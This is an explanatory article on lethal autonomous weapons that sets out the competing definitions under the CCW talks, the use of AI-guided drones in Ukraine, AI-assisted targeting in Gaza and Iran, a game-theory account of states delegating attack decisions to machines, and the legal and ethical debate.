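# Autonomous weapons and conflict with an adversary smarter than humans

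## What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Diplomats call it a lethal autonomous weapon system, or LAWS. Campaigners and newspapers often say "killer robot", which is misleading because most of these weapons look like ordinary guns, missiles and small aircraft. Such weapons were in use before the debate about them began. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the United States Navy developed to protect its ships, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it (Sari, 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*). It fires at missiles and aircraft in places where civilians are mostly absent. Machine learning now allows weapons to recognise a wider set of targets in more cluttered surroundings, and Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous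 weapons talks in Geneva* describes growing alarm over their use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

States have argued about these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) does the detailed work. Three definitions dominate the debate. They come from US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the report that the GGE adopted in September 2026, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes respect for the law of armed conflict. The definitions share a central idea but differ on borderline cases, so the choice between them affects which weapons any new rules would cover. The wording may still change, because in November 2026 the CCW parties gave the experts two more years without settling whether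 the result will be binding, as A News reported.

### The steps of an attack

An attack with a modern guided weapon has five steps. First, a sensor detects an object, as when a radar picks up an echo. A person or machine then classifies the object by comparing its speed, shape or emissions with those of known things, and tracks it, updating its position as it moves. Next, a person or machine selects it, from everything in view, as the object to strike. Finally, the weapon engages the object by using force against it, such as by firing a gun or diving into a vehicle.

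Machines can perform any of these steps, and in many ordinary weapons they already perform most of them. A warship's radar system detects, classifies and tracks objects with little help from the crew. A heat-seeking missile steers itself into an aircraft that a pilot has picked. Neither is an autonomous weapon, because a person selects the target. A weapon is autonomous when the machine both selects and engages targets, with no human decision in between. A 2021 paper by the GGE's chair, which Sari quotes, states that autonomy in other functions alone does not make a weapon autonomous. Phalanx clearly qualifies, because it can search for, detect, evaluate, track and fire on threats, then check whether the shots worked, all without operator input.

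"Selection" is harder to define than this suggests. Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, traces it through NATO's targeting doctrine, in which staff start with a large pool of possible targets and narrow it in stages. NATO's political council decides which sets of targets may be attacked. Analysts rank candidates by their importance to the enemy, a review checks that each is a lawful military objective, and the commander's priorities determine the order of the final list. The crew that fires must still confirm that the object in front of it is the one on the list. When an unexpected target appears, staff apply the same criteria more quickly. An autonomous weapon does only the last part of this work, finding an instance of a kind of object that people have specified. Sari concludes that no existing system performs the whole of target selection and that a definition should depend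 on how the operator and the machine divide the work.

People usually describe that division in terms of a "loop". A person in the loop must approve each attack. A person on the loop can stop the weapon, which otherwise attacks without approval. A person out of the loop can do neither in time. The same weapon can be used in all three ways in one afternoon. A ship's crew may require a button press before each burst (in the loop), then switch the gun to automatic and watch it (on the loop). If a missile arrives before anyone can work out what the gun is firing at, the crew is out of the loop, even though the stop button still works. A weapon that people only supervise is autonomous under all three definitions, since it can fire without any action from them.

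Whoever or whatever does the selecting, international humanitarian law (IHL) binds the people who plan and order the attack.

- **Distinction:** they may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** they may not launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
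- **Precaution:** they must take all feasible care to spare civilians, which includes verifying that the target is a military objective.

Who selects the target matters for the duty of precaution, which includes verifying the target. A commander who launches a weapon against "enemy vehicles in this valley" knows the category of target but not yet which vehicle the weapon will strike. According to Sari, the ICRC holds that the operator must complete the verification before launch. Sari replies that the duty applies to the actual object the weapon strikes, so nobody can complete the verification while that object is unknown.

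### Remote control, automation and AI

Remote control changes where a weapon's operator sits. A pilot who watches a video feed from another continent and decides when to fire is as much in the loop as a pilot in a cockpit. Remote control is easily confused with autonomy because the same airframe can be operated either way, and an observer on the ground cannot tell which is in use. A News notes that public information often fails to establish how far people took part in a particular attack.

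Automation is harder to separate from autonomy. Engineers tend to call a device automatic if it gives a fixed response to a fixed trigger, as a thermostat does, and autonomous if it copes with situations its designers did not list. The difference is one of degree, and a definition based on it can exclude almost anything. In 2018 Michael Biontino, who until shortly before had been Germany's expert at the Geneva talks, told Data News (*Des experts en désarmement se penchent sur les 'robots tueurs'*) that a truly autonomous weapon chooses its target without a built-in library of targets. Few weapons now in service would meet that standard, and it excludes the Patriot air-defence missile, which fires automatically at targets that people have programmed in advance. Biontino conceded that there is a wide grey zone between automatic and autonomous. The three current definitions avoid the problem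 because they depend only on which steps the machine performs, however crude the mechanism.

None of the three requires artificial intelligence either. Phalanx worked without machine learning in 1980, and much military AI sorts images or plans supply routes and does not operate weapons. AI matters because it can make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* singles out non-deterministic AI, which can respond differently to the same input.

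### Three definitions

The ICRC has the shortest definition, which covers weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". The definition is deliberately broad, but the ICRC does not call for a general ban. It wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. One restriction in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would limit targets to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Other objects can stop being military targets. A civilian bus that carried soldiers, for example, may be carrying civilian passengers again by the time the weapon strikes it.

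The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ..." It has a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons, which are "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A weapon's category affects which of the Directive's review rules apply to it. Because of the word "intended", the category depends partly on the weapon's purpose.

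The GGE adopted its text by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), in Greek, gives the core of the text as one or more weapons that can work together to identify, select and engage a target with force, without human intervention. The June 2026 draft was similar but referred to weapons and "functionally integrated technological components" rather than weapons alone. Which weapons count depends mostly on the qualifications around this core.

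The GGE's text and the Directive differ on capability. Shortly before the GGE's text was adopted, the chair said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them, and that neither a system's purpose nor its primary function counts. The Group had considered proposals based on purpose or primary function and had not adopted them. Suppose a weapon can find its own targets, but its owner means to use it only against targets that people have picked. Under the chair's reading, the weapon is classified by its ability. Under the Directive, it arguably fits both categories, since it "can" select targets but is "intended" not to.

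*Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that delegations discovered in September 2025 that they meant different things by "identify". Some meant recognising an object that matches a target profile, which a great many weapons do. Others meant drawing up the profile in the first place, which hardly any weapon does, and the ICRC warned that this reading would exclude many autonomous weapons. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair restored the word for 2026 and added a sub-paragraph to limit the problems it had caused. In the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), that sub-paragraph keeps a system within the definition even if a human operator sets the parameters of the target. The adopted version keeps this principle and so rejects Biontino's test, under which having a library of targets would exclude a weapon from the definition.

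Negotiators also compromised on the word "lethal". The United States, Russia, China, India and others insisted on it because it is in the Group's mandate. Their opponents pointed out that IHL does not classify weapons by lethality and protects objects as well as lives. The compromise keeps "lethal" in the name but adds that a weapon still counts if it is used only to injure people or destroy objects.

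The last qualification excludes a weapon from the text when the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the specific target or, in the wording that was kept, the "specific group of targets". The chair gave the example of a particular formation that the personnel had identified. The text still covers a weapon if people choose only a class of targets and the system determines which of them to hit.

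### Five cases

The table shows whether each of five kinds of system counts as an autonomous weapon under the wording of each definition. A hedged entry means the wording can be read in more than one way.

| System | ICRC | Directive 3000.09 | GGE, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Arguably in | Out, by name | Probably out |
| Ship's close-in gun in automatic mode | In | In | In |
| Loitering munition that searches for radars | In | In, unless an operator chose the particular radars | In, with the same exception |
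| Drone that a person aims and software steers at the end | Out | Out (semi-autonomous) | Out, with a dispute over time and distance |
| Program that lists people for an officer to approve | Out | Out | Out, unless it feeds a weapon directly |

A landmine applies force with no operator present, to a victim nobody has chosen. If a pressure plate "selects" whatever steps on it, the ICRC's wording covers the mine. The ICRC's proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons also covers systems triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", which is almost the phrase that defines an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Convention. The GGE's text adds a requirement that the weapon identify its target, which a pressure plate doesn't do. A sea mine that compares the sound of a hull with a stored signature before it explodes comes much closer to meeting it. The answer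 matters little for mines themselves, since the Directive's scope clause excludes them and the CCW and the 1997 treaty already regulate them, but the case shows how simple a device can be and still raise the question of whether it is an autonomous weapon.

Nobody seriously disputes that the Phalanx close-in gun is an autonomous weapon, but it explains some of the definition's wording. Phalanx shoots at missiles, so a definition limited to killing people might have excluded it. The clause on injury and damage covers it. On the chair's reading, the gun counts even when its crew controls it manually, because it can still operate without them. This threatens navies less than it might seem. Varella reports that several delegations said including a weapon in the definition does not prohibit it, and the ICRC would still allow autonomous attacks on targets like incoming missiles.

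The radar-hunting munition is the clearest offensive example. Harpy, from Israel Aerospace Industries, flies over an area until it detects a radar's transmissions, then dives onto the source. Its operators choose a class of targets, "enemy radars", and a search area, but which radar it hits depends on which one transmits. All three definitions cover this use. If the staff has instead located one air-defence battery and sends the same munition, with the same software, against that battery's radars, the Directive would treat the radars as a specific target group, and the GGE's exclusion appears to apply as well. But the chair's emphasis on capability suggests that the munition would still count as an autonomous weapon, since it can still search for targets itself. He asked delegations to read the provisions together, which leaves some room for legal argument.

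Spending and debate now centre on the aimed drone. A pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and software tracks the image and steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Because a person has selected the target and the machine only engages it, the drone is a guided weapon, like a heat-seeking missile. That description is fair over a few hundred metres, but it becomes less accurate as the interval between selection and engagement grows. In the debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ireland called the exclusion of such weapons a loophole, because the operator's assessment of the target degrades the longer a system operates in space and time. Brazil proposed wording that would tie the exclusion to the moment and circumstances of the attack.

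Bangladesh, Panama and Colombia wanted to change "specific group of targets" to "group of specific targets". Bangladesh argued that under the first wording the machine might still choose which targets to attack within the group, whereas the second meant that a human had chosen each one. South Korea thought the change was redundant. The chair's original wording stayed, with his explanation attached.

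This distinction matters when the software loses track of the vehicle. If it breaks off the attack, the person's choice of target still governs. If it searches for something similar nearby and strikes that, the machine has selected the target, and the weapon has become autonomous mid-flight. The airframe and camera are the same in both cases, so an inspector would have to know how the software responds to losing its target. A definition based on capability at least directs attention to that.

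The program that lists people is a decision-support system, which is software that proposes targets or actions and formally leaves the decision to a person. Israel's Habsora is the best-known example. According to press accounts that Sari cites, it cross-references telecommunications, imagery and location data, for instance to confirm that a flagged telephone is at a given address, before it alerts an analyst. All three definitions exclude such systems because at least one human decision separates their output from any physical effect, however little judgement that decision involves. Sari observes that automation can reduce the operator's role to confirmation, and an officer who approves a list at speed may contribute less judgement than the crew that chose a search area for a Harpy. The elements that the GGE attached to its definition, including human judgement and control and safeguards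 over a weapon's life cycle, would cover the Harpy but not the listing program.

Existing systems can also be combined into an autonomous weapon without anyone building a new one. If a force removed the approving officer and connected the target list to armed drones, the combination would identify, select and engage targets, and the GGE's text covers several weapons and components that work together. Whether such a system counts as autonomous therefore depends largely on whether the human approval is a real decision or a formality.

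### Shared environments and smarter adversaries

These definitions describe only the weapon itself. Its effect in war also depends on the setting and the opponent, and describing those requires two more terms.

A shared environment is a physical or digital space in which both sides act at once, so that each side's moves change what the other faces and neither can pause the contest alone. Two fleets in a strait share an environment, as do an intruder in a computer network and the defenders trying to remove the intruder. If the defenders spend an hour studying the break-in, the intruder changes the network during that hour. Chess is a poor model for a shared environment because the players take turns and the position doesn't change while one of them thinks.

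A smarter adversary is an opponent that reliably, rather than by luck, chooses better actions towards its goals than the people opposing it, whatever its speed or numbers. The definition depends on the quality of the choices, so it doesn't require consciousness. It can apply to a general staff with an excellent planning program as well as to an AI system that acts on its own. An opponent may be smarter than one set of people and not another, or smarter at breaking into networks but very bad at diplomacy.

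Speed, numbers and information are easy to mistake for intelligence. Phalanx reacts faster than any human gunner, but its speed doesn't help it work out that an enemy is sending cheap decoys to use up its ammunition. A thousand drones following the same simple routine can overwhelm a defence that would beat any one of them. A side with good satellite pictures may defeat a cleverer commander who lacks them. One side is smarter than the other if it would consistently make better choices when both had the same information, forces and time to think.

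The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Earlier warning helps against a fast opponent, more interceptors against a numerous one, and concealment against one that sees well. A smarter opponent may foresee any of these and plan around it. One advantage can lead to another to some extent, since a machine that computes quickly can compare more options before each move and may therefore choose better.

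By this standard, the autonomous weapons described above are not smarter adversaries. Sari expects that, for the foreseeable future, they will carry far less processing capacity than a headquarters and do narrow work such as matching an object against a profile. But a program could plan a campaign better than the enemy's staff while people made every decision to fire, and it would then count as decision support under all three definitions.

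## Why armed forces hand decisions to machines

The computers in these weapons are cheap and do narrow tasks, yet armed forces keep letting them carry out more of the attack. Three pressures explain most of this. Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so the drone has to finish the attack alone. Factories can build far more drones than an army has pilots. A force that observes and decides sooner can act before its enemy reacts. The evidence is strongest for jamming and weakest for speed.

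### Jamming and terminal guidance

Many of the strike drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. The video and the pilot's commands travel by radio, and a jammer drowns them out with noise on the same frequencies. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS that draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. When a drone comes within range of such a jammer, the pilot loses control just before it reaches its target. Even a working link can lag by two or three seconds, in which time a vehicle at 60 km/h travels more than 30 metres.

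Terminal guidance, which soldiers also call last-mile autonomy, lets the drone fly the last stretch without the link. With the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system, the pilot flies towards the target area while the screen shows how badly jamming is degrading the signal. If the link weakens, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone is past the jammer. The pilot then finds a target in the video and locks on to it. The onboard computer tracks the target in the image and steers the drone into it, and the pilot can make small corrections if the link survives. The drone is still a guided weapon because the pilot chose the target.

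Longer-range drones need help earlier in the flight, because jamming also disrupts satellite navigation. According to the Ukrainian defence ministry, these drones work out where they are by comparing the roads, rivers and contours below them with stored satellite images (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system*, 2026).

CSIS reports that such guidance raises the success rate from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. An army would then need fewer than two drones per hit on average, down from between five and ten. This roughly matches what CSIS heard about practice, where units needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports a claim by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian firm, that its module raises hit rates two to five times and adds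 10 to 20 per cent to the price of a drone. Even if the module only doubled the hit rate and added 20 per cent to the price, it would cut the cost of each hit by 40 per cent.

These figures come from people who make, buy or fly the drones, not from controlled trials, and the gain depends heavily on the starting hit rate. In 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that the hit rate of manually flown drones had fallen to 30 to 50 per cent, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. From a baseline of 40 per cent, guidance would roughly double the hit rate, well short of the three- to fourfold gain CSIS reports. A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "still raw, unfinished tech" that coped badly with a vehicle crossing uneven ground. A Russian Telegram channel that studies Ukrainian drones credits the Hornet,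 a newer American-developed model, with a success rate above 80 per cent. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* repeats this unverified figure.

Military use of AI-enhanced drones has grown quickly from a very small base. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them in 2024, about half a per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, estimated in Breaking Defense (2025) that the military wanted AI-enhanced drones to make up half of its purchases in 2025. It probably fell well short. The Institute for the Study of War found in 2025 that neither Ukraine nor Russia was yet fielding AI drones at scale (quoted in *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*).

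In September 2026 the Ukrainian ministry claimed that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January. A defence source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in three months, most with AI guidance (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). Outside analysts can confirm much less. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, reports 130 assessed strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May by drones with a range like the Hornet's. A weapons expert writing in Salon concludes that drones with autonomous functions remain a small percentage of the millions deployed, and that no reliable counts exist (*Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, 2026).

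An army can counter jamming without automating its drones. Russia first turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed, and later to networks in which nearby drones relay each other's signals. Onboard guidance has another advantage, though, because a drone that needs no radio link sends out no signals that could reveal where its operator is.

### More drones than pilots

Remote control moves soldiers out of danger without reducing the number an army needs. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukraine attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. According to CSIS, people still operated the machines remotely. Terminal guidance helps somewhat, since soldiers can learn to use it in half an hour to a day, but each drone still needs a pilot until it locks on to its target. One person could direct hundreds of drones only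 if they could fly themselves, avoid each other and divide up the targets.

A swarm is a group of drones that exchange information and adjust to one another. Drones launched together in large numbers do not necessarily do this. Without coordination, twenty drones might dive on the same tank and ignore the nineteen beside it. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the larger change would be in command. Armies have squads, platoons and companies because no commander can give orders to 10,000 soldiers individually, but software might direct 10,000 drones without those layers. Scharre expects this change over the next several decades.

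Actual swarms are small. CSIS found that Ukrainian swarming was limited to small-scale experiments. In 2025 Firstpost, citing the Wall Street Journal, described a night mission in which three drones decided among themselves when to strike a Russian position. The mission demonstrated coordination, but three pilots could easily have managed the same number of drones.

In January 2026 China's state broadcaster showed one soldier controlling more than 200 fixed-wing drones, whose software lets them plan new flight paths when jammed. Nobody outside China has verified the claim, and planning a flight path is a different task from selecting a target.

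The American effort aims for fewer, more expensive machines. The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters, with a target price of about $30 million each, roughly a third of the price of an F-35. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered two competing designs into production and set a goal of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. In October an F-22 pilot gave one of them general tactical instructions in flight, and its software worked out how to carry them out. The Air Force describes the aircraft as semi-autonomous. One of the two designs has switched between two companies' autonomy programs in mid-air, so new software can change how it fights without any change to the aircraft itself.

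Russia aims to build 130,000 large unmanned aircraft a year by 2030 and to adapt Western and Chinese AI models instead of building new ones, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. For a strike drone, Russian engineers need only a program that recognises one class of object and a consumer-grade computer to run it. More than half of the AI-related components that investigators have recovered from Russian drones came from companies headquartered in the United States. On the public evidence, this cheap approach has also gone furthest in removing people from the final decision.

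### Tempo and the decision cycle

The theory behind the pressure for speed goes back to John Boyd, a US Air Force officer who described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting (working out what the information means), deciding and acting. Each action changes the situation and starts the cycle again. If one side completes the cycle in four minutes and the other in ten, the faster side has acted twice by the time the slower side acts, and the slower side's orders fit a situation that no longer exists. Machines can shorten every stage, but delegation matters most in orienting and deciding, where people take time to think.

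Ships already face extreme time pressure, since several missiles may arrive from different directions before a crew can respond. Guns like Phalanx have an automatic mode for that reason. Scharre imagines this kind of machine combat growing over several decades until swarms fight each other along an entire front. People's role would then be roughly like that of a coach during a match, able to change general instructions but unable to intervene in each move.

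Some Chinese military thinkers call the point at which combat outpaces human control a "battlefield singularity". Elsa Kania, an American analyst, made the phrase familiar in English with her 2017 report *Battlefield Singularity*. The evidence so far supports this forecast only for narrow tasks like missile defence, where forces have rarely used the automatic modes in war. The forecast matters in practice because of a question that Scharre attributes to Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors fielded machines that made worse but faster decisions. Such machines might also escalate a conflict before anyone could stop them.

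Today tempo has its clearest effect on how staff choose targets. +972 Magazine and the Guardian reported that Israel used two programs in Gaza, Lavender and the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), to generate and rank targets for a person to approve. The Israeli military rejected this account, telling the Guardian that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Mother Jones reports that the Israeli military detected hundreds of thousands of targets with AI between October 2023 and the end of 2025. Even 200,000 would average more than 240 a day. Detecting a target does not mean ordering a strike on it, but at that rate staff may have too little time to review each one properly.

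Less is public about the 2026 war against Iran. Mother Jones reports that the Pentagon has used AI-powered weapons and tools there, including Claude, a language model from Anthropic, which is in dispute with the Pentagon over such uses. In *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), military AI researcher Gerald Mako also refers to AI-assisted targeting in that war, and adds that under current American practice AI may help to detect, identify and rank targets while a person keeps the final decision. Neither account describes a strike in which a machine chose the target. Based on what is public, Gaza and Iran are both cases of AI supporting human decisions.

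### Attacks without an operator

The best-documented attack by drones that chose their own aim points took place in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. About six Molniyas, which are cheap fixed-wing Russian drones, flew towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. One struck the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing three civilians. Three days earlier, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister had warned that Russia was deploying an autonomous version of the Molniya in large numbers around the city (Levytska, 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*).

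Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence from a New York Times investigation of drones that carried cameras but had no antennas through which an operator could reach them and transmitted no radio signals. Investigators found small, unencrypted Nvidia computers inside, so Ukrainian experts could read the terrain images stored for navigation and the code that listed the kinds of object to attack. They concluded that operators had programmed the flight to a petrol station and left the software to find something there that it recognised, probably the propane tanks.

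The evidence that nobody was flying the drones is strong, but it is less certain what the fatal drone was about to do. The technical findings come from Ukrainian officials and experts. The reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but Meduza notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Those people also died because the drone failed to clear a building, not because software had targeted them.

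The drone's legal category is also debatable. Salon calls this a less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting, since people chose the petrol station and the software chose only the aim point. If the station was the target, the drone resembles a missile that selects which part of a ship to hit, and the GGE's exclusion for specific targets might apply. Hindustan Times instead says that the operators chose an area and the drone searched it for anything in a category it had learned. If so, it was an autonomous weapon under all three definitions. Bondar told the New York Times that this was the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting.

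The purpose of another Russian drone, the V2U, is clearer. It has been in combat since February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Ukrainian analysts who dismantled intercepted V2Us found a computer powerful enough to recognise targets but no components for operator control. CSIS adds that V2Us appeared to select targets independently and to fly in groups, using painted markings to keep track of each other. It concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. That caution seems right, because analysts inferred the drone's autonomy from its parts and behaviour.

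Claims about Ukraine's own attacks rest on testimony. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, has said that in mid-2024 ten drones cut their radio links near the town of Chasiv Yar, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them. Kyiv has not confirmed this and officially maintains that it fields no such systems. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has since told the New York Times that Ukrainian quadcopters killed soldiers in autonomous mode in 2024. A minister's account is stronger evidence than a manufacturer's, but the two men may be describing the same event. Mako notes that weapons like these can leave few operator logs or video feeds to check. Fedorov also described recent tests of a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Nobody has reported any deaths from those tests.

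In 2021, a United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, the year before against retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that the weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that a Kargu-2 had selected a target by itself in that fighting, or that one had killed anybody. The report is nevertheless the source of the common claim that the Kargu-2 was the first autonomous weapon to kill a person.

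Reports of "autonomous guidance" need the same care, because a drone can navigate by itself to coordinates that a person has chosen. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that had autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can also find and select targets without an operator. The guidance alone does not show that the Kyiv strike was an autonomous attack.

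### The delegation game

Mako argues that the first state to make autonomous killing normal will push others to follow, including states that would rather keep people in charge. A two-player game makes this argument precise. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) traces the tradition behind such games to the strategist Thomas Schelling, who held that even in war, some outcomes can benefit both sides. In the table, two rival states, A and B, each choose whether to keep people in the decision to attack (restrain) or hand it to machines (delegate). Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are only illustrative.

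| | B restrains | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A delegates** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint, worth 3 to each, to mutual delegation, worth 1. But if A expects B to delegate, A does better by delegating too, because it gets 1 instead of 0. If A expects B to show restraint, A does better by showing restraint too, because it gets 3 instead of 2. Either matching outcome is therefore stable once both sides expect it. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

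A's choice depends on how much it trusts B. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will restrain itself. Restraint is then worth 3*p* to A on average, and delegation is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Restraint is better when *p* is more than one half. So each state might delegate because it fears the other will, although neither wants that result.

The game would become a prisoner's dilemma if delegating against a restrained opponent were worth 4 instead of 2, because it brought a decisive advantage. Each state would then do better to delegate whatever the other did. Trust would no longer help, because a state certain of its rival's restraint would have the most to gain by exploiting it. Much of the disagreement about an arms race in autonomy is about whether this payoff is closer to 2 or to 4.

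In the milder game, inspection could raise *p*, but autonomy is hard to inspect because it lies in software, which investigators usually see only after a crash. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Its inspectors could measure the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned type or a permitted one that looked identical, but no comparable measurement exists for AI.

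### How well the premises hold

The argument assumes that delegation makes a force stronger, which is true only if the machines work. If unreliability lowers a delegating state's payoff in the table by half a point, restraint is the better choice for A when it puts the chance of B's restraint above one quarter, instead of one half. If unreliability lowers the payoff by more than one point, restraint is better even when B delegates.

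Autonomous weapons are still unreliable. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* cites an expert who said that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could develop an error on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians. Opponents also try to fool the software. In Zaporizhzhia, defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, and Ukrainian firms have to keep retraining their own software against Russian decoys and camouflage. Scharre finds many American officers sceptical because even if a system does well in testing, no test can include everything an enemy will try, and a commander needs to know roughly what a weapon will do before sending it near friendly troops. But software improves, so armed forces that hold back only because these weapons are unreliable may not do so for long.

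Faster decisions may also help a war effort less than the theory of the decision cycle implies. If a strike takes twenty minutes from detection to impact and a person's approval takes two of them, removing the person saves a tenth of the time. The saving is large only where approval makes up most of the delay, as in missile defence. Delegating decisions does not bring shells to the front sooner or train replacements for the dead. Governments also still have to agree to stop fighting, and Scharre expects that, politically, "people will have to suffer and die for wars to end."

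The table also treats delegation as all or nothing, whereas armed forces hand over the steps of an attack one at a time. The large gains in Ukraine came from terminal guidance, where a person still picks the target. No comparable hit rates exist for drones that choose their own targets. Letting the machine choose should add most where nobody knows the target's position at launch, or where there are too few pilots to designate every target. Elsewhere, a lock-on that survives jamming already provides much of the benefit. This suggests much of the present land war is closer to the assurance game than to the prisoner's dilemma, although effective swarms could change that.

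Mako warns that commanders in a hard fight may come to see taking humans out of the decision as a practical necessity, well before their superiors formally approve it. Because an update can give a drone new abilities within a week, an army could start letting machines make decisions along one part of the front without its government ever choosing to.

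## Whether a machine may decide to kill

The four main arguments against autonomous weapons are that machines cannot obey the law of armed conflict, that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does, that killing by algorithm violates the victim's dignity, and that cheap weapons that need no operators would let a few people kill very many. Defenders of the weapons have a serious answer to each. Better engineering would weaken some of these arguments and strengthen others.

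Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack any armoured vehicle it finds within an area of 100 square kilometres during the next hour. The area looks free of civilians at launch. Twenty minutes later, a school bus drives in, and so does an enemy armoured vehicle with a white flag on its aerial, whose crew want to surrender. Engineers have long pursued weapons of this kind. In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) described a planned American munition, LOCAAS, that would search about 85 square kilometres on its own for air-defence missiles and armoured vehicles.

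### The case in favour

The simplest benefit is that fewer soldiers risk their lives. If a drone searches a square, no crew has to drive through it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who campaigns for a ban, told a House of Lords inquiry that this benefit lasts only while one side has the weapons. Once the enemy has them too, soldiers on both sides are in danger. In the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he adds that remotely piloted drones in Ukraine have probably raised casualties among soldiers, because they drop grenades into trenches and help artillery aim.

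Supporters also expect more precise attacks. American and British delegates have told the Geneva talks that automatic target identification can reduce the risk to civilians. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022), Russell replies that this argument assumes armies would use autonomous weapons much as they use piloted drones. If each attack harmed half as many civilians but armies made three times as many attacks, the total harm would rise by half.

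Missile defence is the benefit of autonomous weapons that opponents accept most readily. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which supports a ban, would permit an automatic response when no human could react in time. Otherwise, according to ICRAC (2018), the system should wait for a human decision, and it should never engage people. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) explains that existing missile defences are easier to control because the operator is beside the weapon and can switch it off if the surroundings change. The targets are also shells and missiles in the sky, so the operator can understand what might trigger the weapon. The drone in the example lacks both of these advantages.

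### Distinction and proportionality

The duty of distinction also protects soldiers who have surrendered. To apply it and to judge proportionality, an attacker must be able to recognise objects, understand what people are doing and make value judgements. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Noel Sharkey (2012) argues that machines can do none of these. He concludes that a force that lets them choose targets will break the law, and that states should ban autonomous lethal targeting.

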